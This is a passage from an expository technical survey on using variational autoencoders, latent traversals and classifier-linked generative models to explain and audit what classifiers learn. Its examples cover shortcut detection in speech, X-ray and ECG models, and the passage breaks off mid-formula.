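# Variational autoencoders as summaries of what a classifier has learned

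## Background: classifiers, explanations and variational autoencoders

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph or a heart trace, and returns a probability for each of several classes. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. One compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the other turns any such list back into an input. Each number stands for one way in which the data vary. Researchers use VAEs to describe classifiers by changing a number, generating the matching input and recording the classifier's response. This lets them summarise what the classifier responds to in a handful of factors that a person can look at or listen to. Establishing whether the summary is true of the classifier, or only of the data and the VAE, is harder than producing it.

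Forensic analysts who use detectors of synthetic speech have good reason to want a summary of this kind, because a detector gives each recording a single score and no explanation. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) examined three recent detectors that misjudge only about 4 to 5 per cent of the recordings in a standard test collection. They traced each score back to moments in the recordings and labelled those moments by hand. One detector responded mainly to silences and background noise, another to single speech sounds, and the third to word boundaries and irregularities in the frequency spectrum. A low error rate therefore does not show what a detector has learned. This matters because a detector that relies on unusually clean silence will presumably fail on different recordings from one that relies on badly formed consonants.

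Medicine has the same problem. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review of models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), notes that physicians may hesitate to act on a prediction when they cannot tell whether it is based on the heart's physiology or on an artefact of the recording.

### What a saliency map shows and what it cannot

The usual first tool is a saliency map, an image that marks which parts of an input most affected the classifier's output. If f_c(x) is the probability that the classifier f gives to class c for an image x, and x_i is the i-th pixel of x, then the simplest map sets pixel i to the size of the derivative ∂f_c/∂x_i, which measures how much the probability would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses a hidden layer of the network and produces a coarser heat map.

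Such maps are useful when the feature that matters has a location in the image. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, gives the example of a model that rates a tumour as high-risk. If the map highlights poorly differentiated tumour cells, a pathologist can compare them with the prediction. If it highlights a fold in the tissue or a mark from the scanner, the pathologist has reason to suspect that the model relies on a spurious feature.

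However, many properties have no specific location in an image. According to *Explaining in Style* (2021), which presents an image generator built to explain classifiers, heat maps cannot display attributes such as size or colour, and they show where a change to the image would affect the classification but not what the change should be. A bright patch over a cat's eyes could mean that the classifier responds to wide pupils or to green irises. Similarly, if a map highlights the edges of a pen stroke, the viewer cannot tell whether the stroke's thickness, position or contrast affected the classification.

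If a classifier only averages the brightness of all N pixels and converts the average into a probability, every pixel has the same derivative and the saliency map is a uniform grey. This classifier is easy to describe in words, but the map doesn't reveal that it uses average brightness. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, adds that maps may even do harm in such cases, because viewers who focus on the highlighted parts may give too little weight to general properties the classifier depends on, such as colour and contrast.

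Changing every pixel in the direction that raises the probability, using only the sign of each derivative, usually produces a faint pattern that changes the classifier's output but means nothing to a person. The analyst needs to change one whole property of an input, such as stroke thickness, while leaving the rest alone and producing something that could have occurred in the data. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the last condition with a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan if the number of late payments had been negative. A VAE can make changes that meet these conditions, at least approximately.

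### How a variational autoencoder works

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) assumes that each input x is generated in two steps. First, a code z, which is a list of J numbers, is drawn from a simple fixed distribution. Then x is drawn from a distribution that depends on z. Only x is observed. Each coordinate z_j is a latent factor, and J is usually far smaller than the number of pixels or samples in x. With handwritten digits, one might hope that one factor would represent slant and another stroke thickness.

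The prior, p(z), is a distribution over codes that stays fixed during training. In the standard case, the factors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The encoder is a network that takes an input x and returns a mean μ_j(x) and a standard deviation σ_j(x) for each factor j. These define a normal distribution over codes, q(z|x), so each input corresponds to a range of codes centred on the means. A smaller σ_j(x) means that the encoder fixes factor j more precisely.

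To go further the model has to pick one code from the cloud, and this creates a technical obstacle. Training works by following derivatives back through the network, and a random draw, taken as a black box, has no usable derivative with respect to the mean and spread of the distribution that produced it. There is a general estimator that gets around this, but Kingma and Welling rejected it because its results vary too much from one draw to the next. Their solution, the reparameterisation trick, moves the randomness outside the network. Draw a number ε_j from the standard normal distribution and compute

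z_j = μ_j(x) + σ_j(x) · ε_j.

With mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 and a draw of −0.4, the code is 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.8. The code has the same distribution as before, but it is now an ordinary function of the mean and standard deviation, with derivative 1 with respect to μ_j and ε_j with respect to σ_j. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) presents the same step as a change of variables. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per input was enough, as long as each training step averaged over a batch of about a hundred inputs.

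The decoder is the network that turns the code back into an input. Strictly, it defines a distribution p(x|z). For images with continuous pixel values, it might return the mean of a normal distribution for each pixel, and for black-and-white images, the probability that each pixel is on. "The decoded image" normally means the image made of these means or probabilities, written g(z) from here on.

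Encoder and decoder train together, on a single objective. Ideally one would adjust the decoder until the real data were as probable as possible under the model, which means raising log p(x) for every x in the dataset. But p(x) is an integral over all possible codes, and with a neural network as decoder nobody can compute it. The encoder supplies a way round. For any encoder at all,

log p(x) = L(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ),

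where p(z|x) is the true distribution of codes that could have produced x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence is never negative, so L(x) can never exceed log p(x). Hence its name, the evidence lower bound ("evidence" is an old word for p(x)). Unlike the quantity it bounds, one can estimate it from samples, because it splits into two manageable terms:

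L(x) = E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ),

where E averages over codes z from the encoder's cloud for x.

The first term, which rewards reconstruction, is high when codes drawn from the cloud for x decode to something close to x. For a normal decoder with a fixed spread, it equals, up to constants, minus the squared difference between the original and decoded images. The second term penalises departures from the prior. If training used only the first term, the encoder could shrink every cloud to a point and scatter the points far apart. Each code would then merely identify a training image, and codes in between would not decode to anything sensible. The penalty keeps the clouds wide and close to the centre, so they overlap and neighbouring codes have to decode to similar inputs. This makes it meaningful to move gradually through the latent space.

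When both distributions are normal, the penalty has an exact formula. Each factor contributes

½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ).

For a code with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25), or about 0.82 nats. A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm, equal to about 1.44 bits. The shift of the mean away from 0 contributes 0.5 nats, and the narrowing of the cloud contributes 0.32. A factor whose cloud has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input has a KL divergence of zero and carries no information about the input, because its value is pure noise. VAEs often have several such factors, and the KL divergence is a convenient way to find them. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) counts a factor as informative only if its KL divergence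 is above 0.1 nats.

### Beta-VAEs and latent traversals

A VAE's latent factors need not each correspond to a single recognisable property. For example, a VAE may reconstruct faces well even though one coordinate changes both the angle of the head and the expression. Ideally, the factors would be disentangled, meaning that each controls one separate aspect of the data. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a picture of a small green apple, whose aspects are shape, colour and size. A disentangled code would hold each aspect in its own coordinate, so changing one number would make the apple red without changing its size.

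Their proposal is a one-symbol change to the objective. They pose training as a constrained problem, to reconstruct as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence from the prior below some limit, and the standard method for such problems turns the limit into a multiplier β:

E[ log p(x|z) ] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ).

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE, and a larger β penalises each nat in the code more heavily. The cloud in the earlier calculation used 0.82 nats. In an ordinary VAE, using the factor this way improves the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 0.82; with β = 4 the improvement has to exceed about 3.3. Higgins and colleagues hypothesise that, when the data have independent underlying causes, the code with the lowest penalty stores each cause separately, in line with a prior whose coordinates are independent. This hypothesis is about what training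 tends to do, and the data alone do not determine one correct set of factors. The best β also varies between datasets. They used 5 for images of chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities, and they suggest tuning it by eye or with some labelled examples.

The drawback is a loss of detail. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes this trade-off to the code's limited capacity. Whatever does not fit through the code is missing from the reconstruction, and fine texture tends to be lost first. One remedy is to start training with a tight limit on the KL divergence, which favours separate factors, and then raise the limit step by step so that detail can return. Patlatzoglou and colleagues train their ECG model this way. Neither term of the objective involves the classifier, so a detail that contributes little to reconstruction can be lost even if the classifier's decision depends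 on it.

To find out what a factor controls, researchers make a latent traversal, a row of decoded inputs in which one factor varies and the others stay fixed. They encode an input, take the means as its code, and replace the j-th coordinate with a series of values, commonly from −3 to 3, which covers more than 99 per cent of the prior. They then decode each code and lay the outputs side by side. Because a factor can behave differently depending on the starting image, Higgins and colleagues print several rows from different images. A person then looks at the rows and names the factor. Higgins and colleagues named one factor of their face model image saturation, a property that a saliency map cannot mark because it has no location in the image.

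The viewer chooses the name, and may name a factor that mixes two properties after only one of them. Traversals are still widely used, as *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) notes. They also work for signals other than images. In a traversal of a single heartbeat, a wave may grow taller from left to right, or the interval between two waves may lengthen. Cardiologists already use wave heights and intervals to read ECGs.

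### Where the classifier meets the VAE

A traversal by itself describes the data. For it to describe a classifier, the variational autoencoder and the classifier must be connected, which can be done in four places.

The classifier may be *queried after training*. The researcher trains a VAE on the data without reference to the classifier, then decodes a traversal, feeds each output to the classifier and records f(g(z)). If the probability of "eight" climbs steadily as the strokes of a digit thicken, the summary includes thickness. Alternatively, the researcher encodes the whole dataset and looks for statistical relations between the factors and the classifier's outputs. Both methods work with a black-box classifier. The risk, which follows from the objective just described, is that the VAE may leave out features the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* gives the example of a generator trained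 on retinal images, which will not necessarily reproduce the signs of a particular disease. If it does not, querying cannot reveal that a classifier relies on those signs.

The generative model's training loss can instead include the outputs of the classifier, which stays frozen. For example, a classifier-consistency loss penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on a reconstruction and on the original. *Explaining in Style* trains its generator, StylEx, with a penalty of this kind, the KL divergence between the classifier's output on the generated image and its output on the original. (StylEx is a generative adversarial network rather than a VAE, so its generator trains in competition with a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones.) *GenFacts* (2025) applies the idea to a VAE for time series. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues divide the latent factors into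 two groups and add a term to the objective that rewards a strong influence of the first group on the classifier's output. In their illustration, the classifier detects colour, so training should place colour in the first group and shape, which the classifier ignores, in the second. These methods generally require derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to its input, so access to the outputs alone is not enough.

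A VAE can also encode the classifier's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute between the input and the class probabilities. *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention* (Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues, 2022) uses discrete VAEs, whose codes take a limited set of values, and alters the encoded representation so that the predicted class changes. Another model then renders the original and altered representations as images, and the difference between the two images is the explanation. This VAE works on the classifier's own internal representation, which excludes anything the earlier layers discarded. But the method requires access to the network's internals, and the additional model that produces the images can introduce errors.

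Finally, a new classifier may be *built on the latent factors*. Its input is the code and nothing else. In the simplest version, logistic regression, the probability of disease is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum,

b + w_1 μ_1(x) + … + w_J μ_J(x),

so that each weight w_j states how strongly the factor counts and in which direction, while a traversal shows what the factor looks like. FactorECG, a system from Van de Leur and colleagues, follows this plan. *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony*, a review in cardiology, describes how its VAE, trained on 1.1 million ECGs, reduces the shape of a heartbeat to 21 factors, which then enter conventional prediction models. Patlatzoglou and colleagues also build on latent factors. Here there is no older classifier to explain. The analyst replaces the opaque model with a more readable one and accepts whatever the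 code has lost.

The first three connections also allow a different use, the search for counterfactuals. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that the classifier assigns to a different class. A bank's customer might learn that the credit model would have approved an application with monthly spending 10 per cent lower. With a decoder at hand, the search runs over codes instead of pixels: starting from some code, adjust z to reduce

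loss( f(g(z)), desired class ) + λ · cost(g(z)),

where the cost typically measures the distance from the original input and λ sets its weight. Since every candidate passes through the decoder, the result tends to look like real data. *GenFacts* begins its search from a typical code of the desired class. When the VAE encodes activations, the search moves through encoded activations and a separate model has to make the result visible.

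### Faithfulness and plausibility

A post hoc explanation is produced for a classifier that has already been trained. It is global if it concerns the classifier's behaviour in general and local if it concerns the decision on one input. An intrinsic explanation is instead part of the model's own design, such as the weights in a classifier built on latent factors. *Interpretable EEG Microstate Discovery via Variational Deep Embedding* (2026), a study of brain recordings, counts VAE decoders as intrinsic explanations for generative models and notes that post hoc methods are not guaranteed to match a model's internal reasoning. That is fair, but calling an explanation intrinsic does not guarantee a match either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs the same testing as any other. For example, the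 weight on a latent factor is an exact part of the classifier's calculation, but people name the factor after looking at a traversal, and that name is not part of the calculation.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the classifier itself has learned and uses. The plausibility of a generated input is the degree to which it looks like real data. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, draw nearly the same distinction for counterfactuals and provide ways to measure both. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausible" more broadly, for any explanation that people find convincing. The two senses are close, since realistic images are convincing, but an expert can still find a traversal made of realistic images to be an odd account of a disease.

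Fidelity, a third term in this literature, causes confusion because writers define it differently. Some treat it as a synonym for faithfulness, while Altmeyer and colleagues reserve it for agreement with the classifier's predictions, which is a much weaker requirement. They show why with a counterfactual search that has to turn a handwritten nine into a seven. One method edits the pixels directly, and its result still looks like the original nine. Another searches the latent space of a VAE and produces a convincing seven. Both results have full fidelity because the classifier gives each a high probability of being a seven. But the second looks convincing partly because the VAE has its own model of what sevens look like, and the classifier may have learned nothing similar.

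In that example, we can only suspect that the explanation is unfaithful. In a made-up case, an explanation can be plausible but clearly unfaithful. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats sicker patients and also prints a tiny marker in the corner of every image. The classifier relies on the marker alone. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is irrelevant to the intended task. A VAE trained on the same images reproduces the lungs but leaves out the marker because it covers so few pixels. An analyst looks for the latent factor that best predicts the classifier's output across the dataset and finds one that controls the cloudiness of the lungs, since the patients with cloudy lungs mostly come from the hospital with the marker. Traversing this factor produces realistic images that run from clear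 lungs to cloudy ones, and a radiologist would find them a plausible explanation of the classifier's output. The explanation is false because the classifier uses only the marker.

The analyst could have caught this mistake by feeding the decoded images to the classifier, whose output would have stayed flat across the row. The radiologist's approval was no substitute for this test because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful. If they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation in a few factors only approximates a classifier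 with perhaps millions of parameters, and will deviate from it on some inputs. It is reasonable to demand that the explanation be faithful enough for a given use, on a given range of inputs.

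## Relating the factors of a VAE trained on data alone to a classifier's decisions

The analyst in the pneumonia example trained a VAE on the X-rays without involving the classifier, and only afterwards looked for the factor that best matched the classifier's output. This arrangement is the simplest and takes the least computation, since one VAE can be reused for every classifier that reads the same kind of input. In *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation risks being circular if its features come from the classifier itself, whereas a separate VAE supplies features that don't depend on the classifier. But because nothing ties the VAE's factors to the classifier, the analyst needs a rule for deciding which ones matter to its decisions.

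### Association across a dataset

*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) ranks factors in two ways. Both first encode every input x in a dataset and keep the means μ_j(x) as its code.

One way is to compare the classes, a single factor at a time. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of values is the average distance by which one would have to move the values of one set to turn it into the other, using the most economical matching. For two lists of equal length, it is enough to sort both, pair them off and average the differences. If a factor takes the values −1, 0 and 1 in three healthy patients and 1, 2 and 3 in three sick ones, every pair differs by 2, so the distance is 2. Where there are more than two classes, Müller and colleagues take the largest distance between any two of them, the maximum pairwise Wasserstein distance:

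MPWD(j) = max over classes a, b of W( p(z_j | y = a), p(z_j | y = b) ).

The alternative is to freeze the encoder, attach a single linear layer that predicts the class from the code, and train only that layer. If θ_jc is the weight that connects factor j to class c, the factor's score is

pred(z_j) = Σ_c |θ_jc|.

These scores can disagree. Suppose one class has values close to 0 and the other is split evenly between −2 and 2. The Wasserstein distance is then about 2, but the linear layer gives the factor almost no weight, because raising its value doesn't consistently favour either class. The linear layer also weighs all the factors together, so if two carry the same information, it may divide the weight between them, and each will look less important than it would alone.

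Both measures are correlational and don't involve changing any input. They also don't require a classifier, because y can be either the dataset's labels or the classes that a classifier assigns. The meaning of the ranking depends heavily on which is used.

### Through the decoder to the classifier

If the analyst has access to the classifier's derivatives, there is a more direct question to ask: how would the output respond to a small change in one factor? Joining the decoder g to the classifier f gives a single function of the code, and by the chain rule

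∂f(g(z))/∂z_j = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) · (∂g_i/∂z_j),

where g_i is the i-th pixel of the decoded image. The first term in each product is the saliency map. The second is the amount by which the factor changes that pixel. Take the classifier that only averages brightness, whose saliency map was a uniform grey. A factor that brightens the whole image raises every pixel, so the products add up to a large derivative. A factor that slants a pen stroke brightens some pixels and darkens roughly as many others, so the products nearly cancel. The factor scores therefore reveal what the map could not.

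This derivative describes the effect of a very small intervention on the input, so it is only valid near the starting code. When the classifier is almost certain, the derivative can be close to zero even for the factor that the decision depends on. Running a whole traversal through the classifier avoids this problem and needs no derivatives. AttFind, the search procedure that accompanies StylEx, also scores factors by finite changes.

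The classifier may also respond differently to the reconstruction g(z) than to the original image x. Apicella and colleagues therefore add back what the VAE lost. They compute the residual r = x − g(z) at the original code and explain the function f(g(z) + r), which equals f(x) at that code. They hold r fixed while the factors vary. The explanation then concerns the decision on the real image, but any part of that decision that depends on the residual cannot be attributed to a factor.

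Layer-wise relevance propagation scores the factors. It starts with the classifier's score for a class and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer, through the classifier and then the decoder, until every latent factor has a share. Relevance comes from the classifier's own calculation, so it is not a correlation, but it doesn't measure the effect of an intervention either, because the input never changes.

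Apicella and colleagues tried this on a network they had fine-tuned to label photographs of faces as male or female, using a beta-VAE with 10 factors. Varying the two most relevant factors seemed to change the length and style of the hair. To check the ranking, they added noise to the factors one after another, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the probability of the original class. If the ranking is right, the probability should fall faster than when the noise is added in random order. They plot both curves, averaged over 50 faces, and describe their results overall as encouraging. This test intervenes on the input, and it is a better reason to trust a ranking than the plausibility of hair as a cue. However, it is hard to compare with tests of saliency maps because, as they point out, noise in one factor can alter the entire image, whereas the usual tests replace only a region.

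### Shortcuts in six datasets

To find shortcuts, Müller and colleagues needed a human judge as well as a ranking. For each high-ranking factor, the judge looks at a traversal from the lowest to the highest value the factor takes in the dataset, and can also inspect the real images with the most extreme values. The judge then decides what the factor represents and whether it is a legitimate basis for the classification. Müller and colleagues regard this step as unavoidable because statistics alone cannot show whether a correlation makes sense. For example, a person cannot learn from a set of lemon photographs alone that the camera's distance is irrelevant to the quality of the fruit.

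Besides traversals, a saliency map can also show what a factor represents, by marking the pixels that most affect the encoder's value for it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, found that the readability of such maps seemed unrelated to how strongly the VAE disentangles its factors, so a judge who relies on them should not expect a larger β to help.

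The VAEs had 32 factors, except for the one trained on lemons, which had 10. In all six datasets the spurious factor was among the top three by both measures:

| Dataset | Label to predict | Spurious factor | Rank by Wasserstein distance | Rank by linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof | genuine or synthetic speech | silence at the start | 2 | 2 |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 3 | 3 |
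| Colored MNIST | digit group | colour | 1 | 1 |
| COVID-19 | infected or not | patient's position | 1 | 2 |
| Lemon Quality | good, bad or no fruit | zoom level | 1 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | water bird or land bird | background | 2 | 3 |

Some of these shortcuts were created deliberately. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, with 95 per cent of the birds matching their background. In the version of Colored MNIST used here, the colour indicates the correct group for 99.5 per cent of the digits. Others arose by accident. The COVID-19 dataset combines X-rays of infected patients from one collection with X-rays of uninfected patients from another, and the infected patients appear closer to the scanner. In the speech data, which the VAE received as spectrograms, a silent opening is a sign that the recording is genuine, and earlier detection models had already exploited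 this.

Müller and colleagues conclude that a judge only needs to review the top three factors to find a shortcut if there is one. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from six datasets. Five of the shortcuts were already known, so it was clear what to look for in the traversals. Every dataset also contained a shortcut, so the study can't show how often a judge would report one that isn't there. The best evidence comes from the lemon dataset, where the method revealed that close-up photographs mostly show bad fruit, a shortcut that, as far as Müller and colleagues know, nobody had identified before.

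The method also took some tuning. For each dataset, Müller and colleagues searched for the largest β at which every factor still carried information, and the resulting values ranged from 1.25 for speech to 10 for the celebrity photographs. Even so, the COVID-19 factor is a mixture. As the patient moves away from the scanner in the traversal, the appearance of the lungs changes too. Müller and colleagues count this as a success because the judge can still see the change of position. That is reasonable for auditing a dataset, but it would be a serious flaw in a description of a classifier, because a classifier that responded to this factor might be responding only to the lungs. Müller and colleagues cite the theorem that no method can guarantee disentangled factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

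Müller and colleagues also compared their results with heat maps from an ordinary image classifier. On the lemons, the heat maps marked brown patches for bad fruit and mostly background for good fruit, which hints at the zoom level. On the celebrity photographs, they marked hair, foreheads and eyes, but did not reveal the gender shortcut. Müller and colleagues count this in the VAE's favour. However, the VAE's ranking came from the dataset, not from the classifier that produced the heat maps. If that classifier judged hair colour from the hair itself, there was no gender shortcut for its heat maps to show.

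### Replacing the labels with the classifier's outputs

The same caution applies to the whole study. Müller and colleagues related factors to the labels in each dataset, so they found what a classifier *could* exploit. The ranking of factors would be the same for two speech detectors even if one relied on the opening silence and the other, trained on trimmed versions of the same recordings, had never encountered it.

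The same formulas can be applied to the classifier's outputs instead of the labels, which makes the ranking depend on the classifier. But a detector that is nearly always right produces outputs that nearly match the labels, so whatever correlates with the labels will also correlate with the outputs. On untrimmed recordings, the scores of the detector that ignores silence would still correlate with silence, because genuine recordings have more of it. An analyst could check whether longer silences go with higher scores among genuine recordings alone. This removes the link through the label, but not links through other properties that vary with silence. Adding or removing silence and running the detector again is the more conclusive test.

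Cardiology researchers have adopted the version that uses the classifier's outputs. In *Artificial intelligence−enhanced electrocardiography for hypertension*, Sau, Barker and colleagues (2025) trained a network on about 1.16 million ECGs to predict who would develop high blood pressure. To explain its predictions, they trained a separate VAE on heartbeats and fitted a linear regression that predicts the network's score from the VAE's latent factors. They then drew traversals of the three factors with the largest t-values (325, 177 and 174). These showed a delay in the spread of the electrical signal through the ventricles, the height of the QRS complex (the sharp spike that marks the contraction of the ventricles) and variation in the T wave that follows it.

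A t-value is a regression coefficient divided by its standard error, and it grows with the number of observations. Within one regression it is a fair way to rank factors, but values in the hundreds are a poor guide to how much of the score a factor accounts for. In a regression on a million ECGs, a t-value of 174 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.17 between factor and score, with the other factors held constant. The factors' names also need to be interpreted with care. A delay in the ventricles normally widens the QRS complex, yet Sau and colleagues report a correlation of just 0.05 between the network's score and QRS duration. This may be because they adjusted the score for age and body size in that analysis, or because the factor includes more than its name suggests.

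A more informative number would be the share of the variance in the network's output that all the factors explain together. Without it, a list of the top three factors looks equally convincing whether the factors explain most of the output or very little of it. The network's accuracy can't replace this number. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography derived body mass index as a predictor* (Pastika, Sau and colleagues, 2024) used a VAE to explore which ECG shapes went with the predictions of a network that estimates body mass index. The network's estimates account for 43 per cent of the variance in measured body mass index, but that figure doesn't show how much of the variance in the estimates the factors explain.

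The VAE may not capture everything a network relies on. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* (Liang, Sau and colleagues, 2025) explains networks that predict leaking heart valves from ten seconds of ECG. Its VAE, however, learns from median beats, which each condense a recording into one typical heartbeat. An irregular rhythm therefore cannot show up as a factor, however much a network relies on it. Fine detail is also lost. Patlatzoglou and colleagues note that even their largest VAE drops faint, rapid components of the signal.

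What remains makes medical sense. Liang and colleagues found that a broad QRS complex mattered for all three valves they studied, while the shape of the P wave, which records the activity of the atria, mattered for the mitral and tricuspid valves but not the aortic valve. Of the three, only the mitral and tricuspid valves connect the atria to the ventricles. Liang and colleagues take such findings as evidence that the networks are biologically plausible. But the same pattern would appear if the networks relied on something else that accompanies enlarged atria, so it is weaker evidence about what they use.

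The procedure is still in use. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2026) trains a VAE on median beats to interpret a network's predictions. The confusion between labels and outputs also persists. *Temporal trends in myocardial ischemia risk estimated from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2026) has a passage on "features contributing to model predictions", but the regression in it relates the factors of a plain autoencoder to the patients' ECG abnormalities and does not use the model's predictions.

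### Dividing the latent space

Müller and colleagues leave it to a person to separate shortcuts from valid features. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, try to make training do it. Their VAE departs from the arrangement described so far because it learns from labels as well as inputs. They divide the latent factors into two blocks, A and B. The decoder receives both, but a classifier C, trained at the same time, receives only A. Training minimises

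−L(x) + λ · CE( y, C(μ_A(x)) ),

where L is the usual VAE objective, CE is the cross-entropy (a standard penalty for wrong predictions) and λ sets its weight. Yang and colleagues expect block A to fill up with the shortcut, because a shortcut predicts the label well and takes little information to store. Block B has to hold whatever else the decoder needs. They then discard C and train a new classifier on B.

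To see what each block contains, they keep one block of an image's code, replace the other with random values from the prior, and decode the result. In one experiment, they placed a small blue square on 90 per cent of the photographs of blond people. When they kept A and randomised B, the decoder produced varied faces, all with the square. When they kept B and randomised A, it produced faces much like the original, only some of which had the square.

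Their test on coloured digits also includes this section's arrangement as a baseline, with a classifier trained on the codes of an ordinary, separately trained VAE. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier using shape alone can reach 75 per cent at best. Colour predicts the label better than shape during training, but the relation between colour and label is reversed in the final test. The baseline classifier scored 89.7 per cent on data like the training data and 11.4 per cent after the reversal, so it had evidently learned the colour. The classifier on block B scored 72.5 and 72.4 per cent. A VAE trained on data alone thus keeps the colour in its codes, and a classifier trained on those codes will use it as a shortcut. This is why Müller and colleagues' linear layer is useful for finding shortcuts.

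On chest X-rays from two sources with different rates of pneumonia, Yang and colleagues found that the division raised accuracy in the worst-served group of patients from 10.3 to 57.8 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 85.0 to 59.9 per cent. They attribute the fall to the VAE, which models X-rays too poorly to keep all the useful signs. They also concede that some shortcuts, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, are not simple to store. It seems just as troublesome that block A should capture the legitimate feature instead if that happens to be the simplest. This is why Müller and colleagues, who discuss Chroma-VAE, still want a person to make the final judgement. Block A also shows what a classifier trained alongside this VAE picks up, so a hospital that already has a pneumonia detector learns from it only what its detector might be doing.

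### Exploring a classifier by hand

*From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) presents LAPEX, a system that examines an existing classifier without using rankings. LAPEX trains a beta-VAE on the classifier's training data and displays the latent space as a two-dimensional map. It decodes each point on the map to an image, runs the classifier on that image, and colours the point by the predicted class. Users can pick two points and move a slider between them to see the image and the prediction change together. The colours therefore show the classifier's actual predictions, though on generated images. If the VAE has more than two factors, the map is only a flat slice through the latent space and leaves out most combinations of factors.

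Vanbrabant and colleagues compared LAPEX with a static map of real data points in a study with 16 participants, all with a background in computing. The classifiers recognised handwritten digits and items of clothing. Participants scored 63 per cent with the static map and 90 per cent with LAPEX on questions about how an image would have to change for the classifier to assign it to another class. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to measure an effect of that size reliably. Scores did not differ significantly on questions about where the boundary between two classes lies.

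In another task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how far they would trust the classifier there. One region contained no real data. It was blank in the static map, but LAPEX filled it with generated images that the classifier labelled confidently. Nine of the 16 participants then ranked it higher than before, five of them above a region where real images of different classes overlapped and four above a region of real images from a single class. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far they are from real data. They also state that the map does not faithfully represent the classifier's decision space, and that users should treat what they find there as hypotheses.

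## Training the generative model with the classifier's outputs

LAPEX and the other methods in the last section test a classifier on images from a VAE that was trained without it. If the VAE's factors do not match the properties that the classifier distinguishes, these methods cannot produce a simple description, because every factor will affect the classifier's output a little. Adding the classifier's outputs to the training loss changes the factors that the VAE learns.

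### Separating the factors that matter from the rest

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues divide the latent factors into K "causal" factors, α, and L other factors, β. (This β is unrelated to the weight in a beta-VAE.) The decoder g turns α and β into an input X, and the classifier turns X into a class Y. Training is meant to make α affect Y and β affect only the appearance of the input, while the two together still reproduce the data.

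They describe this with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Arrows lead from α and β to X, and from X to Y, which is the classifier's output, not the true label. No arrow leads into α or β. α and β have the same role in the graph. They differ because the classifier ignores whatever β controls.

The next ingredient is a measure of influence. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use information flow, which Ay and Polani proposed in 2008. It depends on the distinction between observing that α has some value and setting it to that value, written do(α). For each value of α, one asks how far the distribution of classes after the intervention, p(y | do(α)), departs from its average p̄(y) over all interventions:

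I(α → Y) = E_α [ Σ_y p(y | do(α)) · log( p(y | do(α)) / p̄(y) ) ].

Replacing do(α) with α in the information flow gives mutual information, the usual measure of statistical dependence. In the pneumonia example, the cloudiness of the lungs and the classifier's output both depend on the hospital, so their mutual information is high. But changing the cloudiness alone doesn't change the output, so the information flow is zero.

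In the graph just described, nothing causes α, and α is independent of β, so no common cause can link α to Y. Observing that α equals 1 is then exactly as informative about Y as setting it to 1, and information flow equals mutual information:

C(α, Y) = I(α; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | α).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when two classes are equally likely and 0 when the class is certain. C is therefore the amount by which knowing α reduces uncertainty about the classifier's decision, with β averaged out. C captures any kind of dependence on α, including kinds that simpler measures can miss. For example, if very thin and very thick strokes both raise the probability of a class, the average effect of thickening a stroke may be close to zero even though C is not.

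Training maximises

C(α, Y) + λ · D,

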